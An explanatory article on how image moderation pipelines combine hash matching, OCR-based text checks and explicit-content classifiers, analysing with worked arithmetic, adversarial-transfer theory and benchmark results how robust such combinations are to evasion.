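# Image moderation pipelines that combine text reading with explicit-content classifiers: how robust they are to evasion

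## How a pipeline that reads text and examines pictures reaches a decision

Image moderation is the screening of pictures uploaded to services such as social networks, marketplaces and file stores, to find those that break the law or the service's rules. Large services receive far more pictures than their staff could look at, so software makes most of the first decisions. This software is usually a pipeline, meaning a sequence or set of detectors with rules that combine their outputs to allow an upload, block it or send it to a person. One detector may estimate how likely the picture is to show nudity, while another extracts any words in it and checks them. Together they catch violations that either would miss alone. The combination may also make the pipeline harder to evade, because a forbidden image altered to get past one detector may still be stopped by another. How much harder depends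 on the design, starting with which detectors run.

### One upload, stage by stage

A photograph of friends in swimwear on a beach, with "Happy 40th, Maria!" written across the sky, breaks no rule on most services.

The pipeline first computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the image, and looks it up in a database of fingerprints from known illegal images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches near copies but occasionally produces a false match. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, set out how certain services should look for intimate images shared without consent. They favor perceptual matching and allow cryptographic matching only for video that the available hashes do not otherwise cover. According to Jasper's *How we detect, remove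 and report child sexual abuse material* (2022), about 90% of the child sexual abuse imagery Google reported was already known.

Hash matching cannot help with a picture that nobody has catalogued, such as the beach photograph. The next stage is the explicit-content classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to show nudity or sexual activity. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes conventional classifiers of this sort as having two parts. A feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a smaller component uses those numbers to label the picture safe or unsafe. Suppose the classifier gives the beach photograph a score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 because of the swimwear.

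The pipeline then runs optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds text in an image and turns it into characters. A text classifier scores the resulting string for categories such as threats, hatred and sexual language. *OCR Moderation*, documentation from the software vendor Hive, describes a single service that performs both steps in twelve languages and also returns the text's position and any matches with profanity or other patterns. The text classifier receives only the string, so it gives "Happy 40th, Maria!" a score close to zero whatever the picture shows.

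The pipeline now has no hash match, a middling picture score and a negligible text score, so it publishes the photograph and no employee looks at it. If the picture score had been higher, the pipeline might have blocked the upload or queued it for human review. Human review practices vary with the severity of the category. Jasper writes that trained staff at Google review every newly found image of suspected child abuse before the company reports it. Google's *What is CSAM?* explains that confirmed images then add to the set of hashes used in the first stage. For detected intimate images, Ofcom's draft asks only that people review "an appropriate proportion", taking into account the reliability of the tool, the severity of the harm and the effect of a wrong decision on the uploader, but if nobody verified a hash when it entered the database, the first match with it should go to review.

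### What each detector cannot find

An explicit-content classifier has no explicit imagery to detect when someone types a threat on a plain grey background, and OCR returns an empty string for an explicit photograph without words. Running both addresses these gaps, but products have not always done so. In *Image Analysis OCR for Data and Content Compliance*, a Microsoft blog post, dybe (2024) wrote that risky content embedded in images used to be a "blind spot" for staff who monitor workplace messages with one of the company's tools.

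A pipeline that runs both a text detector and an image detector can still miss images whose meaning depends on the words and picture together. A photograph of a rubbish tip is harmless and so is the sentence "Our new neighbours have arrived", but together they can be abuse, and two detectors that each receive only the text or only the picture may both return low scores. Google's developers placed this problem outside the scope of ShieldGemma 2, their image safety model. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) quotes their statement as a reason for adding OCR to its own child-safety pipeline.

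Words can also make a picture acceptable. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture to Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the picture had a Portuguese title and eight photographs of symptoms with written descriptions, and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose. The Board found that Meta's software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese and removed the post with no person involved. A picture classifier that reported the nudity would have been correct, but the pipeline also needed to read the words to recognise that the post was allowed.

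### From scores to a decision

A detector gives an image a numerical score and flags the image if the score is above a set threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free service that other companies can build on, includes an example in which a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and is flagged. OpenAI advises developers to treat such scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that policies based on particular scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

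Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The miss rate is the share of violating images that a detector lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted images that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Regulators and developers often use recall, the share of violating images that the detector catches, and precision, the share of flagged images that violate the rules. Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. If users upload a million permitted images and a thousand violating ones, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% flags 10,000 permitted images and 900 violating ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong.

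All of these figures also depend on people's judgments about which images violate the rules. Qu and colleagues labelled about 13,000 images for their benchmark, with two of them labelling each image and a third breaking ties. Their agreement score was 0.47, which they call moderate, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This alone is reason to treat small differences in miss rate between detectors with some suspicion.

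With several detectors, the operator needs a rule for combining them. (Researchers call several models whose outputs feed one decision an ensemble.) Three simple rules cover most of what follows:

- Under the any-flag rule, the pipeline stops the image if at least one detector flags it.
- Under the majority rule, it stops the image if at least half of the detectors flag it.
- Under the confirmation rule, it stops the image only if a second detector agrees with the first.

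Stopping an image can mean blocking it or sending it to the review queue. With two detectors, the majority rule gives the same result as the any-flag rule, since one flag is enough to reach half.

A majority rule makes sense for detectors that answer the same question, such as three separate nudity classifiers, but works badly for detectors that look for different things. The text classifier would flag the threat on the grey background, but a nudity classifier and a check for faked images would not, so a majority rule over those three would publish it. The any-flag rule suits specialized detectors better, but it adds up their false alarms and doesn't let a caption overrule a flag on the picture. Under a pure any-flag rule, the Brazilian post would have stayed down even with perfect OCR. Keeping it up requires a pipeline in which the text can overrule a flag on the picture or a second detector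 must confirm that flag. If confirmation is required, a failure by either detector can release an image that the other would have stopped.

### Parallel and staged pipelines

In a parallel pipeline, every detector runs on every image. Vendors supply these detectors. For example, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists one service that scans text and another that scans images, both for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm. A customer can call both for each upload.

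A staged pipeline runs a later detector only when an earlier result makes it necessary, mostly to save money. Google Cloud lists added cost and latency as the drawbacks of using a second model call as a filter, and small delays and fees matter at millions of uploads a day. Panchal and colleagues run a fast picture classifier and an object detector on every image, and add a language model only if those results look unsafe or ambiguous, or if OCR finds text.

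The two designs can differ greatly in security even when they contain the same models. If an early stage can clear an image by itself, a mistake there prevents the later stages from running, so a pipeline with four detectors may apply only one. The condition that triggers a later stage therefore matters as much as the quality of that stage. In the design of Panchal and colleagues, the presence of text is enough to trigger it, so the pipeline still checks the caption on an innocent-looking picture. Outsiders can seldom tell how a given platform has arranged its stages, and they lack figures on what each one contributes. For child abuse material, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*, platforms do not usually disclose how many images each type of technology detected.

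### Models that merge the stages

A vision-language model can assess an image and its text together, which in principle deals with the example of the rubbish tip and its caption. Documentation from 2025 and 2026 shows vendors adopting this approach unevenly. In 2025, Microsoft described a preview service that accepts an image and its accompanying text in one request, runs OCR if the customer switches it on, and returns a severity level for each of four kinds of harm. Google Cloud goes further in *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*, offering a general-purpose model as the moderator. The operator writes its policy in ordinary language, and the model applies it to text, images, video or audio.

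In such a system, the wording of the instruction can act as the threshold. Google's sample instruction for a related use, screening what users type to an AI agent, includes the sentence "If you are unsure, say safe." Like a higher numerical threshold, this reduces false alarms but lets more unsafe material through. Google advises customers to measure precision and recall on both benign and unsafe material, which is the only way to find out how large these effects are.

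OpenAI's moderation service only partly merges text and image checks. The same model accepts both and scores sexual content in both, but its hate and harassment categories cover text only. An image sent alone scores 0 in those categories because the model did not check for them, so the 0 does not show that the image is clean. OpenAI also handles child abuse material separately. It tells customers never to send known or suspected images of it to the general model, and offers approved organisations a dedicated classifier. All of these products leave hash matching and human review outside their single pass, so "merged" in 2026 mostly means that the two middle stages have become one.

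### Ordinary error and deliberate evasion

The removal of the Brazilian post was an ordinary error, since nobody had altered the image to mislead the software. Evasion is deliberate, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) treats it as interference in which an adversary modifies the input so that a model's prediction serves the adversary's aim. Such a modification is a perturbation, a change that leaves an image's meaning clear to people but may change a model's output. Perturbations can also be innocent, as when a phone or website resizes a picture. A miss rate measured on ordinary uploads does not account for evaders, who can look for a version of an image that passes.

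Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially blocked images that pass after being altered, separately from the miss rate. It excludes images the detector would have missed anyway, so it cannot replace the miss rate.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can inspect the model. A black-box attacker can see only its answers, as is usual for someone outside a platform. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs against it. According to NIST, adaptive attackers matter because researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection because images that fool one model tend to fool others they were not made for, an effect called transfer.

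Transfer matters for pipelines because joint evasion requires one altered image to get past every detector that would have stopped the original. This would be rare if detectors erred independently, but their failures may be correlated, meaning that they miss the same images more often than they would if their errors were independent. One reason to suspect this is that four of the five conventional classifiers Qu and colleagues examined use the same feature extractor, a model called CLIP. A picture classifier and an OCR system have less in common. It is unclear whether merging them into one model helps. NIST calls this an open challenge, citing some work in which models that combine images and text resist attacks better and other work in which attacks on both at once succeed.

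### Who bears the mistakes

When a pipeline misses an intimate image shared without consent, the person in the picture is harmed. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse describes profound psychological, professional and relational effects, made worse by the struggle to get images removed and the fear that they will resurface. More than 369,000 women in the UK experience such abuse each year, according to an estimate by the organisation behind StopNCII, a database of hashes that people create from their own intimate images. Ofcom (2026) published the estimate in September, when it opened an enforcement programme with fines of up to 10% of global revenue. When a pipeline misses images of child abuse, a child may remain unidentified while the abuse continues. This is one reason to use classifiers that find new material. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures recommends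 them for certain services, subject to the parliamentary process.

Wrongful blocking harms both uploaders and the people who would have seen the post. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), which discusses a later dispute over Meta's nudity rules, notes that inconsistent moderation affects women's rights to expression and health. In the Brazilian case, the Oversight Board had asked Meta to improve its detection of text laid over images, to tell users when software had moderated their content, and to let them appeal to a person in certain cases. Similar removals continued after that decision. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more awareness posts, some showing mastectomy scars, that the company removed under its nudity policy and reconsidered only after the Board raised them.

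A blocked uploader may at least learn of the mistake and appeal. Someone whose image slips through may not know that it is online.

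## Why one altered image may have to fool several detectors

An altered image has to fool both the text detector and the explicit-content classifier only if both would have stopped the original, as they would an explicit photograph with an explicit caption. If an explicit photograph contains no text, only the explicit-content classifier can stop it, so altering it to fool that classifier is enough to get it through, however good the OCR is.

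Adding a detector can give a pipeline coverage of a kind of violation it could not find before, or redundancy, where a second detector can catch a violation the first one misses. Adding OCR to a nudity classifier mostly adds coverage, while adding a second nudity classifier adds only redundancy. Protection against joint evasion comes from redundancy, so the number of detectors in a pipeline is a poor guide to how many an attacker has to fool with a given image.

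### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 violate its rules, and assume for now that every violating image has both an explicit picture and explicit words. The picture classifier misses 10% of the violating images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The text detector misses 20% and wrongly flags 2%. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

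| Arrangement | Violating images missed | Permitted images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture classifier alone | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Text detector alone | 200 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Both, any-flag rule | 20 | about 29,770 | 3% |
| Both, confirmation rule | 280 | about 200 | 78% |

Under the any-flag rule, a violating image gets through only if both detectors miss it, which happens 10% × 20% = 2% of the time. A permitted image goes unflagged only if both detectors pass it (99% × 98% = 97.02%), so the rule flags 2.98% of the 999,000 permitted images. The confirmation rule flags an image only if both detectors flag it. It catches 90% × 80% = 72% of violating images, misses 28%, and flags 1% × 2% = 0.02% of permitted ones.

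The 2% depends entirely on independence. At one extreme the two detectors never miss the same image, and the any-flag rule misses nothing. At the other, the text detector misses every image that the picture classifier misses, and the pipeline lets through 10%, exactly as many as the picture classifier would alone. Anything in between is possible, and separate test results for the two detectors cannot narrow the range. Only a test that runs both on the same images can. (The confirmation rule's miss rate moves in the opposite direction, from 30% down to 20%, because the two rules' miss rates always add up to 30% here.)

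Detectors can fail on the same images even if they have nothing in common internally. Suppose a tenth of the violating images are small or blurred. The picture classifier misses 55% of these and 5% of the clear ones, and the text detector misses 65% and 15%. Their overall miss rates are then 10% and 20%. If their errors were independent across all violating images, a rule that flags an image when either detector does would miss 2% of them. If the errors are independent only within each group, the rule misses 4.25%, because small or blurred images are hard for both detectors.

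Coverage changes the totals even more. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 violating images are explicit pictures without words, 300 are offensive text on harmless pictures, and 100 are both. If the detectors' errors are independent on the last group, the any-flag rule misses 60 of the first group, 60 of the second and 2 of the third. Only one detector could have caught 120 of those 122 missed images. If we ignore accidental flags from the wrong detector, a confirmation rule can stop only images that violate in both ways, so it catches just 72 of the 1,000. Such a rule makes sense for two detectors that look for the same thing, but little sense for a text detector and a picture classifier.

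### Joint evasion as an overlap

These miss rates describe unaltered images. An attacker searches among altered versions of an image, which can be treated as points in a space where similar versions lie close together. Each detector flags one region of this space and accepts the rest. Under the any-flag rule, the pipeline accepts only the overlap of the accepted regions, so joint evasion requires a point in that overlap that is close enough to the original for people to see the same content. Under the confirmation rule with two detectors, the pipeline accepts everything that either detector accepts, so an attacker can concentrate on the weaker one.

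If the existing detectors' thresholds stay the same, adding a detector under the any-flag rule either shrinks the overlap between accepted regions or leaves it unchanged. But the second detector in the example above tripled the number of false alarms, and an operator who raises both thresholds to reduce the false alarms enlarges both accepted regions.

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, give a way to measure the overlap between alterations that fool different models. They use each model's gradient, which lists how fast the model's output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. An alteration has a size and a direction (which pixels change, and which way). If a model behaves almost like a straight-line function close to the image, half of all directions lower its confidence in the right answer and half raise it. For two models,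 the share of directions that lower both models' confidence depends on the angle between their gradients. That share is a half if the gradients point the same way, a quarter if they are perpendicular, and zero if they point in opposite directions. For n independently trained models, Adam and Speciel expect roughly 1 in 2ⁿ directions to lower every model's confidence, or one in sixteen for four models.

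That fraction is not the probability of evasion, because lowering a score slightly is much easier than pushing it below a threshold, and an attacker who can see gradients does not choose directions at random. Adam and Speciel add that three copies of one well-hardened model could resist better than three different weak models, although the copies share half of all directions and the weak models only about an eighth. Their second measure, which is closer to what an operator would want to know, divides the rate at which an attack fools all the models together by the product of the rates at which it fools each one. The result applies only to that attack. Independent failures would give a value near 1. If an attack beats one detector on 50% of images, another on 40% and both on 30%, the value is 1.5, and the second detector adds less protection than its 40% rate suggests.

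### Counting the directions that fool every detector

A finer version of the argument, from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), counts only directions in which altering an image produces a wrong answer. It uses the loss, a number that rises as a model's answer gets more wrong. Let g be the gradient of the loss, ‖g‖ its length, ε the size of the largest alteration allowed, and γ the rise in loss needed to produce a mistake. If the loss rises in a straight line, the steepest permitted step raises it by ε‖g‖. When this is more than γ, some steps that only partly follow the gradient will also produce a mistake.

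Tramèr and colleagues asked how many such steps can exist at right angles to one another, which is a way of counting independent directions. Each step must have at least a share γ/(ε‖g‖) of its length along the gradient. By Pythagoras, the squares of those shares cannot add up to more than 1 when the steps are perpendicular. The maximum is therefore

k = ε²‖g‖² / γ²,

rounded down, and never more than the number of pixel values. A model whose steepest step raises the loss by a little over six times the necessary amount has about 40 independent directions in which it can be fooled.

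*D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) extended this to several detectors at once. Its detector of AI-generated images splits an image into frequencies, from broad gradations of tone to fine detail, and gives each of several models a separate set. Since no two models use the same frequency, their gradients are always perpendicular. Under the any-flag rule, an alteration must fool all n models. If the models are similar, it must raise the sum of their losses by at least nγ. The gradient of that sum is only √n times as long as a single model's gradient, because the individual gradients are perpendicular. The formula squares both quantities, so its numerator grows by a factor of n and its denominator by n², and the number of directions falls by a factor of n.

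In this result, the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Hooda and colleagues also give a bound for alterations measured by the largest change to any single value, in which the number of shared directions falls by a factor of n². If one detector has 40 directions, four similar detectors with disjoint inputs have 10 in common under the first measure and 2 under the second (40/16, rounded down).

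The squared factor is the less secure of the two. Its proof requires a direction to succeed only on average, and it appears to assume wrongly that the detectors must share the cap on the largest single change. If each detector responds only to its own inputs, as the proof also assumes, one alteration can reach the cap on every detector's inputs at once. Forty perpendicular directions for each detector could then be combined, one from each set, into forty perpendicular directions that fool all four detectors. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is on the alteration's overall size, because a change aimed at one detector then leaves less allowance for the others.

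The majority rule gives weaker protection. If two flags out of four stop an image, the attacker has to fool three detectors, and the same algebra leaves 13 directions under the overall-size measure. The lemma in D4 assumes that fooling half the detectors is enough, which would leave 20 directions. The two counts agree when the number of detectors is odd.

### What the count leaves out

An attacker needs only one direction, so cutting the number from 40 to 10 does not cut the risk to a quarter. By this formula, it would take 41 similar detectors to reduce the count of 40 to zero. Having fewer directions probably does slow an attacker who has to search by trial and error, and the black-box tests that Hooda and colleagues ran support this. The formula is also a first-order approximation that treats the loss as a straight line. The loss of a real model curves, so the approximation becomes less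 reliable as the alteration gets larger.

The comparison favors the ensemble. Hooda and colleagues compare four detectors with one of the four, and each of those uses only a fraction of the image's frequencies. An operator would want to compare the four with the single full detector it could run instead. Suppose one member of the ensemble has 40 directions and the ensemble has 10. The lemma allows the full detector to have 15, which would make the ensemble a modest improvement, or 8, which would make the ensemble worse.

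Disjoint inputs are the hardest condition to carry over to moderation. Hooda and colleagues could divide the frequencies among detectors because signs of AI generation are spread so widely across the frequencies that about 6% of them are enough for good detection. They found that subsets of pixels lack this redundancy, and they know of no feature space that has it for standard object recognition. Recognising nudity is probably closer to object recognition than to detecting the traces of an image generator.

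OCR and picture classifiers read the same pixels, so nothing guarantees that their gradients are perpendicular. They may still be close to it. A text detector should respond mostly to pixels in and around the lettering, and a nudity classifier mostly to pixels that show skin and bodies. The algebra behind the overall-size bound extends easily to the cases in between. If every pair of n similar detectors has gradients with the same cosine c (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular), then the single-detector count shrinks to a fraction

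(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

of what it was. For four detectors and 40 directions, this leaves 10 when c is 0, 17 when it is 0.25, 25 when it is 0.5, and all 40 when it is 1. Quite mild alignment uses up a good part of the benefit.

The same fraction appears in a theorem about models that perform several tasks. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) studied networks in which one shared component extracts features and separate branches use them for tasks such as labelling objects and estimating depth. They defined vulnerability as the largest change in average loss that a small alteration can cause. For M independent tasks, vulnerability is proportional to 1/√M, because the tasks' gradients partly cancel when averaged. It falls less when tasks are correlated, and if all pairs are equally correlated, it is proportional to the square root of the fraction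 above. Compared with a single task, four independent tasks halve the vulnerability, while four tasks with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it by only about a fifth. Mao and colleagues say that tasks in computer vision are usually correlated.

This is the closest the theory comes to covering a vision-language model that judges text and picture in one pass, or several classifiers built on one feature extractor, as four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* were. But it concerns the average loss across tasks, which an alteration can raise a great deal by ruining performance on one task and leaving the others intact. The any-flag rule would still stop that image, so evading every detector is harder than raising the average loss.

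When two detectors' gradients are perpendicular, a step against one neither helps nor hinders against the other, so the attacker has to fool both within a single limit on how much the image can change. The detectors conflict only when their gradients are opposed, so that progress against one makes the other more likely to flag the image. None of these results gives a reason to expect such conflict between OCR and nudity detection. The mathematics also fits OCR poorly because it uses a straight-line approximation, which assumes that a detector's output changes gradually with the pixels. OCR outputs a string of characters for the text classifier, and each character is either read correctly or not, so a small change to the image may have no effect while a slightly larger one may change a word.

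### When an evasion carries over to another detector

An attacker who cannot see any detector's gradients has to craft the altered image on a substitute model and rely on transfer, which means the image also fools the real detectors. Transfer also matters within a pipeline, because a second detector adds little protection if images that fool the first tend to fool it too.

On images of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions in which an image could be altered to fool one simple network, and 24.87 of these (56%) also fooled a second, deeper one. For two networks of a more image-specific type, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24 (15%), so a single figure for transfer would be misleading. They also measured the distance from images to each model's boundary, where its answer changes. In most cases, the two models' boundaries were closer to each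 other than either was to the image, so an alteration that went slightly past the first model's boundary also crossed the second's. Training the second model on altered images widened the average gap between the boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63 units, still well short of the 1.64 units between the image and the first boundary.

Alterations do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit images on which alterations made to fool a linear model failed to fool a quadratic one, although both models were accurate and easy to fool directly. Two vulnerable detectors therefore do not necessarily share the same weaknesses. Handwritten digits are small, simple images, so none of these numbers can be assumed to hold for photographs.

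*TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower limits on how likely an alteration is to transfer from one model to another. In its main theorems, an alteration transfers if both models classify the original correctly and both give the attacker's chosen wrong answer afterwards. The limits depend mainly on two properties of the models. One is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients. The other is smoothness, measured by β, which limits how quickly a model's gradient can change in direction or size as the image changes. A smaller β means a smoother model, and when β is 0 the gradient is the same everywhere.

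The lower bound on transfer has roughly the form C − K√(1 − S), where S is the smallest gradient similarity at any input and C and K depend on each model separately. As the gradients align, the square root shrinks and the bound rises. Roughness lowers the bound, but rough models don't necessarily share fewer weaknesses, because actual transfer can exceed the bound.

The upper bound is more useful to a defender:

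probability of transfer ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

S is the largest gradient similarity at any input, and the two ξ terms are the models' average losses on unaltered images. ℓ is the smallest loss of either model on the attacker's chosen answer before any alteration, B is the largest gradient length, and ε is again the size of the alteration. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

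In an invented example, the average losses are 0.1 each, ℓ is 4, εB is 1.8 and βε² is 0.2. If the gradients can point the same way, the ceiling on transfer is 100%, so it guarantees no protection. If the gradients are never closer than perpendicular, the ceiling drops to about 28%. With the same limit on the gradients but rougher models, so that βε² is 0.7, it rises to 88%.

Low similarity between two models' gradients guarantees little by itself, because a gradient describes a model only at one point. Two rough decision boundaries can zigzag around the same line, at right angles to each other almost everywhere but never far apart, so an attacker who crosses one has very nearly crossed the other. If the models are smooth, gradients that are perpendicular at the image stay close to perpendicular for some distance around it, and the boundaries have to separate. *TRS* therefore trains ensembles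 for both low gradient similarity and smoothness.

An operator could not calculate this ceiling for a working pipeline, because it requires the highest similarity and the steepest gradient over all possible inputs. In addition, ℓ is a minimum over the whole input space, which includes images that really do belong in the attacker's chosen category and have a low loss for it. That alone may make the denominator negative. The theorem is more useful for showing which properties matter and that the protection disappears as alterations grow. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) relaxes one unrealistic assumption by giving each model its own smoothness and gradient size instead of shared limits, which suits a pipeline whose detectors have little in common.

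Later papers mostly still link transfer to similarity between models, but they disagree about how to measure similarity. For linear models, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer depends directly on how alike the models are. *DRIFT* (2025) compares versions of one model that process the image through different filters, using the squared cosine between their gradients. Squaring discards the sign, so exactly opposed gradients score as high as identical ones, even though a small step that fools one version then makes the other harder to fool. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that models hardened against attack largely ignore many pixels, but a cosine taken over the whole image counts those pixels as if they mattered. Two hardened detectors could therefore seem unrelated by that measure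 and still be vulnerable to changes in the same few places.

Smoothing models can also make altered images transfer more easily between them. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) studied the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a model's output can change as the image changes, whereas the β in *TRS* limits how much the gradient can change. Lowering the constant made each of three image networks harder to fool on its own but increased transfer between them. The paper also proves that the gap between two models' average losses on altered images can exceed the gap on unaltered ones by at most 2Lε, where L is the constant and ε is the maximum size of the alteration. A small L therefore limits how differently the alteration can affect the two models' average losses. This could also happen because both models resist the alteration, so the proof does not by itself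 establish more transfer. The paper presents the connection as a conjecture supported by its measurements.

A higher transfer rate does not necessarily mean more joint evasion, either. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of successful alterations against one model that also fool another, so it doesn't measure how often the first model is fooled. If an attack fools the first of two detectors on 50% of images and 40% of those alterations transfer, it fools both on 20% of images. If hardening cuts the first figure to 20% and raises transfer to 70%, joint evasion falls to 14%, so the pipeline is safer despite its higher transfer rate.

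## Benchmark tests on unaltered images

If a detector misses an unaltered explicit photograph, the uploader doesn't need to alter it to evade that detector. Error rates on unaltered images therefore limit what any combination of detectors can achieve. Researchers measure these rates with benchmarks, collections of images that people have already labelled safe or unsafe. Most published scores are mediocre, and very few show how often two detectors miss the same image, which is what pipeline designers most need to know.

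### Single classifiers on UnsafeBench

To build UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues searched two large collections with 158 phrases describing unsafe content. They took 5,815 images, which they treated as real-world, from LAION-5B, an index of images from web pages, and 7,117 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. They discarded 2,786 that they could not call safe or unsafe, including blurry pictures and some with unidentifiable text, so the benchmark leaves out some of the images that would be hardest for OCR to read. The remaining 10,146 images, 4,048 of them unsafe, fall into 11 categories from a content policy for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. The categories include sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, but also politics, health and spam, so a picture of a campaign rally can count as unsafe.

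Qu and colleagues tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models. Seven of the eight cover sexual content, and the table gives their F1 scores in that category. F1 combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. It equals twice the number of violating images caught, divided by that doubled number plus the number of misses and false alarms. The last row is a simple calculation added for comparison.

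| Classifier | Real-world images | AI-generated images | All 1,054 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA (vision-language) | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP (vision-language) | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4V (vision-language) | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
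| A rule that flags every image | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.786 |

Flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.786, because 683 of the 1,054 images are unsafe. Only GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, has a higher overall score. The other six could still be useful, since F1 doesn't count permitted images correctly left alone, and those make up most of the correct decisions on a platform. But an F1 of 0.78 on this benchmark is not by itself evidence of an ability to tell unsafe images from permitted ones.

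Qu and colleagues attribute the gap between real and AI-generated images largely to training data. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real photographs and score lower on generated images, which differ in style, layout and visual noise. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and scores lower on real ones. Part of the gap may instead come from the smaller share of unsafe images in the generated half, a difference that alone lowers the score of the flag-everything rule by six points. The generated images also come mostly from Stable Diffusion, so the results may not apply to newer generators.

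Newer moderation models tend to be vision-language models. *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reported that general-purpose models of this kind outperformed older moderation tools. *Shieldstral* (2026), a small model that answers yes-or-no questions about an operator's policy, had an average F1 of 0.838 on benchmarks that combine images and text. Its developers measured this themselves on a different mix of tests, so the score is not comparable with those in the table.

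UnsafeBench includes two simple combinations. The first flags an image if either NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for morally objectionable pictures in general, flags it. Its F1 is 0.665 across the categories that the pair covers. Combining the two mainly adds coverage, because NudeNet handles only sexual content, which Q16 does not cover. The second combination gives GPT-4V three differently worded instructions and takes a majority vote. GPT-4V scored 0.61, 0.68 and 0.71 with the individual instructions and 0.709 with the vote. Voting therefore did no better than the best instruction, though it would protect an operator who did not know which wording was best.

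In one place, the benchmark comes close to measuring how often two models miss the same images. Q16 missed 30.6% of the 160 hateful images (about 49), and GPT-4V missed 14.4% (about 23). If their errors were independent, they would have about seven misses in common. Qu and colleagues write that both models passed 58 images with hateful content, which is more than either missed in that category. The count may include images filed under other categories, and it cannot be turned into a joint miss rate.

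### Adding a text stage

KidsNanny, a commercial child-safety system that Panchal and colleagues described in March 2026, is much closer to a complete pipeline. Its first stage runs an image classifier and an object detector on every image. Images that look unsafe or ambiguous, or that contain text, go to a second stage, which combines OCR with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The language model receives the extracted words, the object labels and, according to the paper's abstract, the classifier's decision, all as text, but it never receives the image itself.

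The language model makes the final decision whenever it runs, so it can release an image that the first stage flagged or block one that the first stage passed. This makes the design neither an any-flag rule nor a pure confirmation rule. The design also relies heavily on the object detector, because the language model has little other information when a flagged photograph contains no words.

Panchal and colleagues tested the system on the same 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench. The counts below follow from their percentages.

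| | Visual stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.27% | 81.40% |
| Unsafe images missed, of 683 | 75 | 73 |
| Safe images flagged, of 371 | 133 | 123 |
| Time per image | 11.7 ms | 120 ms |

The second stage produced a net improvement of 12 images, mostly by withdrawing false alarms. Panchal and colleagues do not report how many verdicts it corrected or how many new mistakes it made, and they leave significance tests to future work. Twelve corrections and no new mistakes would be strong evidence of a real improvement, but if the stage made 56 corrections and 44 new mistakes, chance could easily explain the gain.

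On the single graphics card used in the tests, a million images would take a little over three hours with the visual stage alone and about 33 hours with the full pipeline. Most uploads should skip the second stage, which lowers the average time. However, the system has to check every image for text to decide whether to run that stage, so the minimum time per image must be somewhat higher than the 11.7 milliseconds that the classifier and object detector take.

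The evidence for the text stage comes mainly from 44 images whose safety depends on the words in them. The full pipeline flagged all 25 unsafe images, but it also flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones (42%), giving a precision of 75.76%. With so few images, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 67%. The perfect recall is also uncertain, because a system that misses 11% of such unsafe images would still catch all 25 about one time in twenty.

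Panchal and colleagues call the text stage the primary detection mechanism for these images, but they did not publish the visual stage's results on them. Across all 683 unsafe images, the full pipeline caught only two more than the visual stage. Either the visual stage had already flagged at least 23 of the 25, in which case the text stage added little detection here, or the language model cleared other unsafe images that the visual stage had caught.

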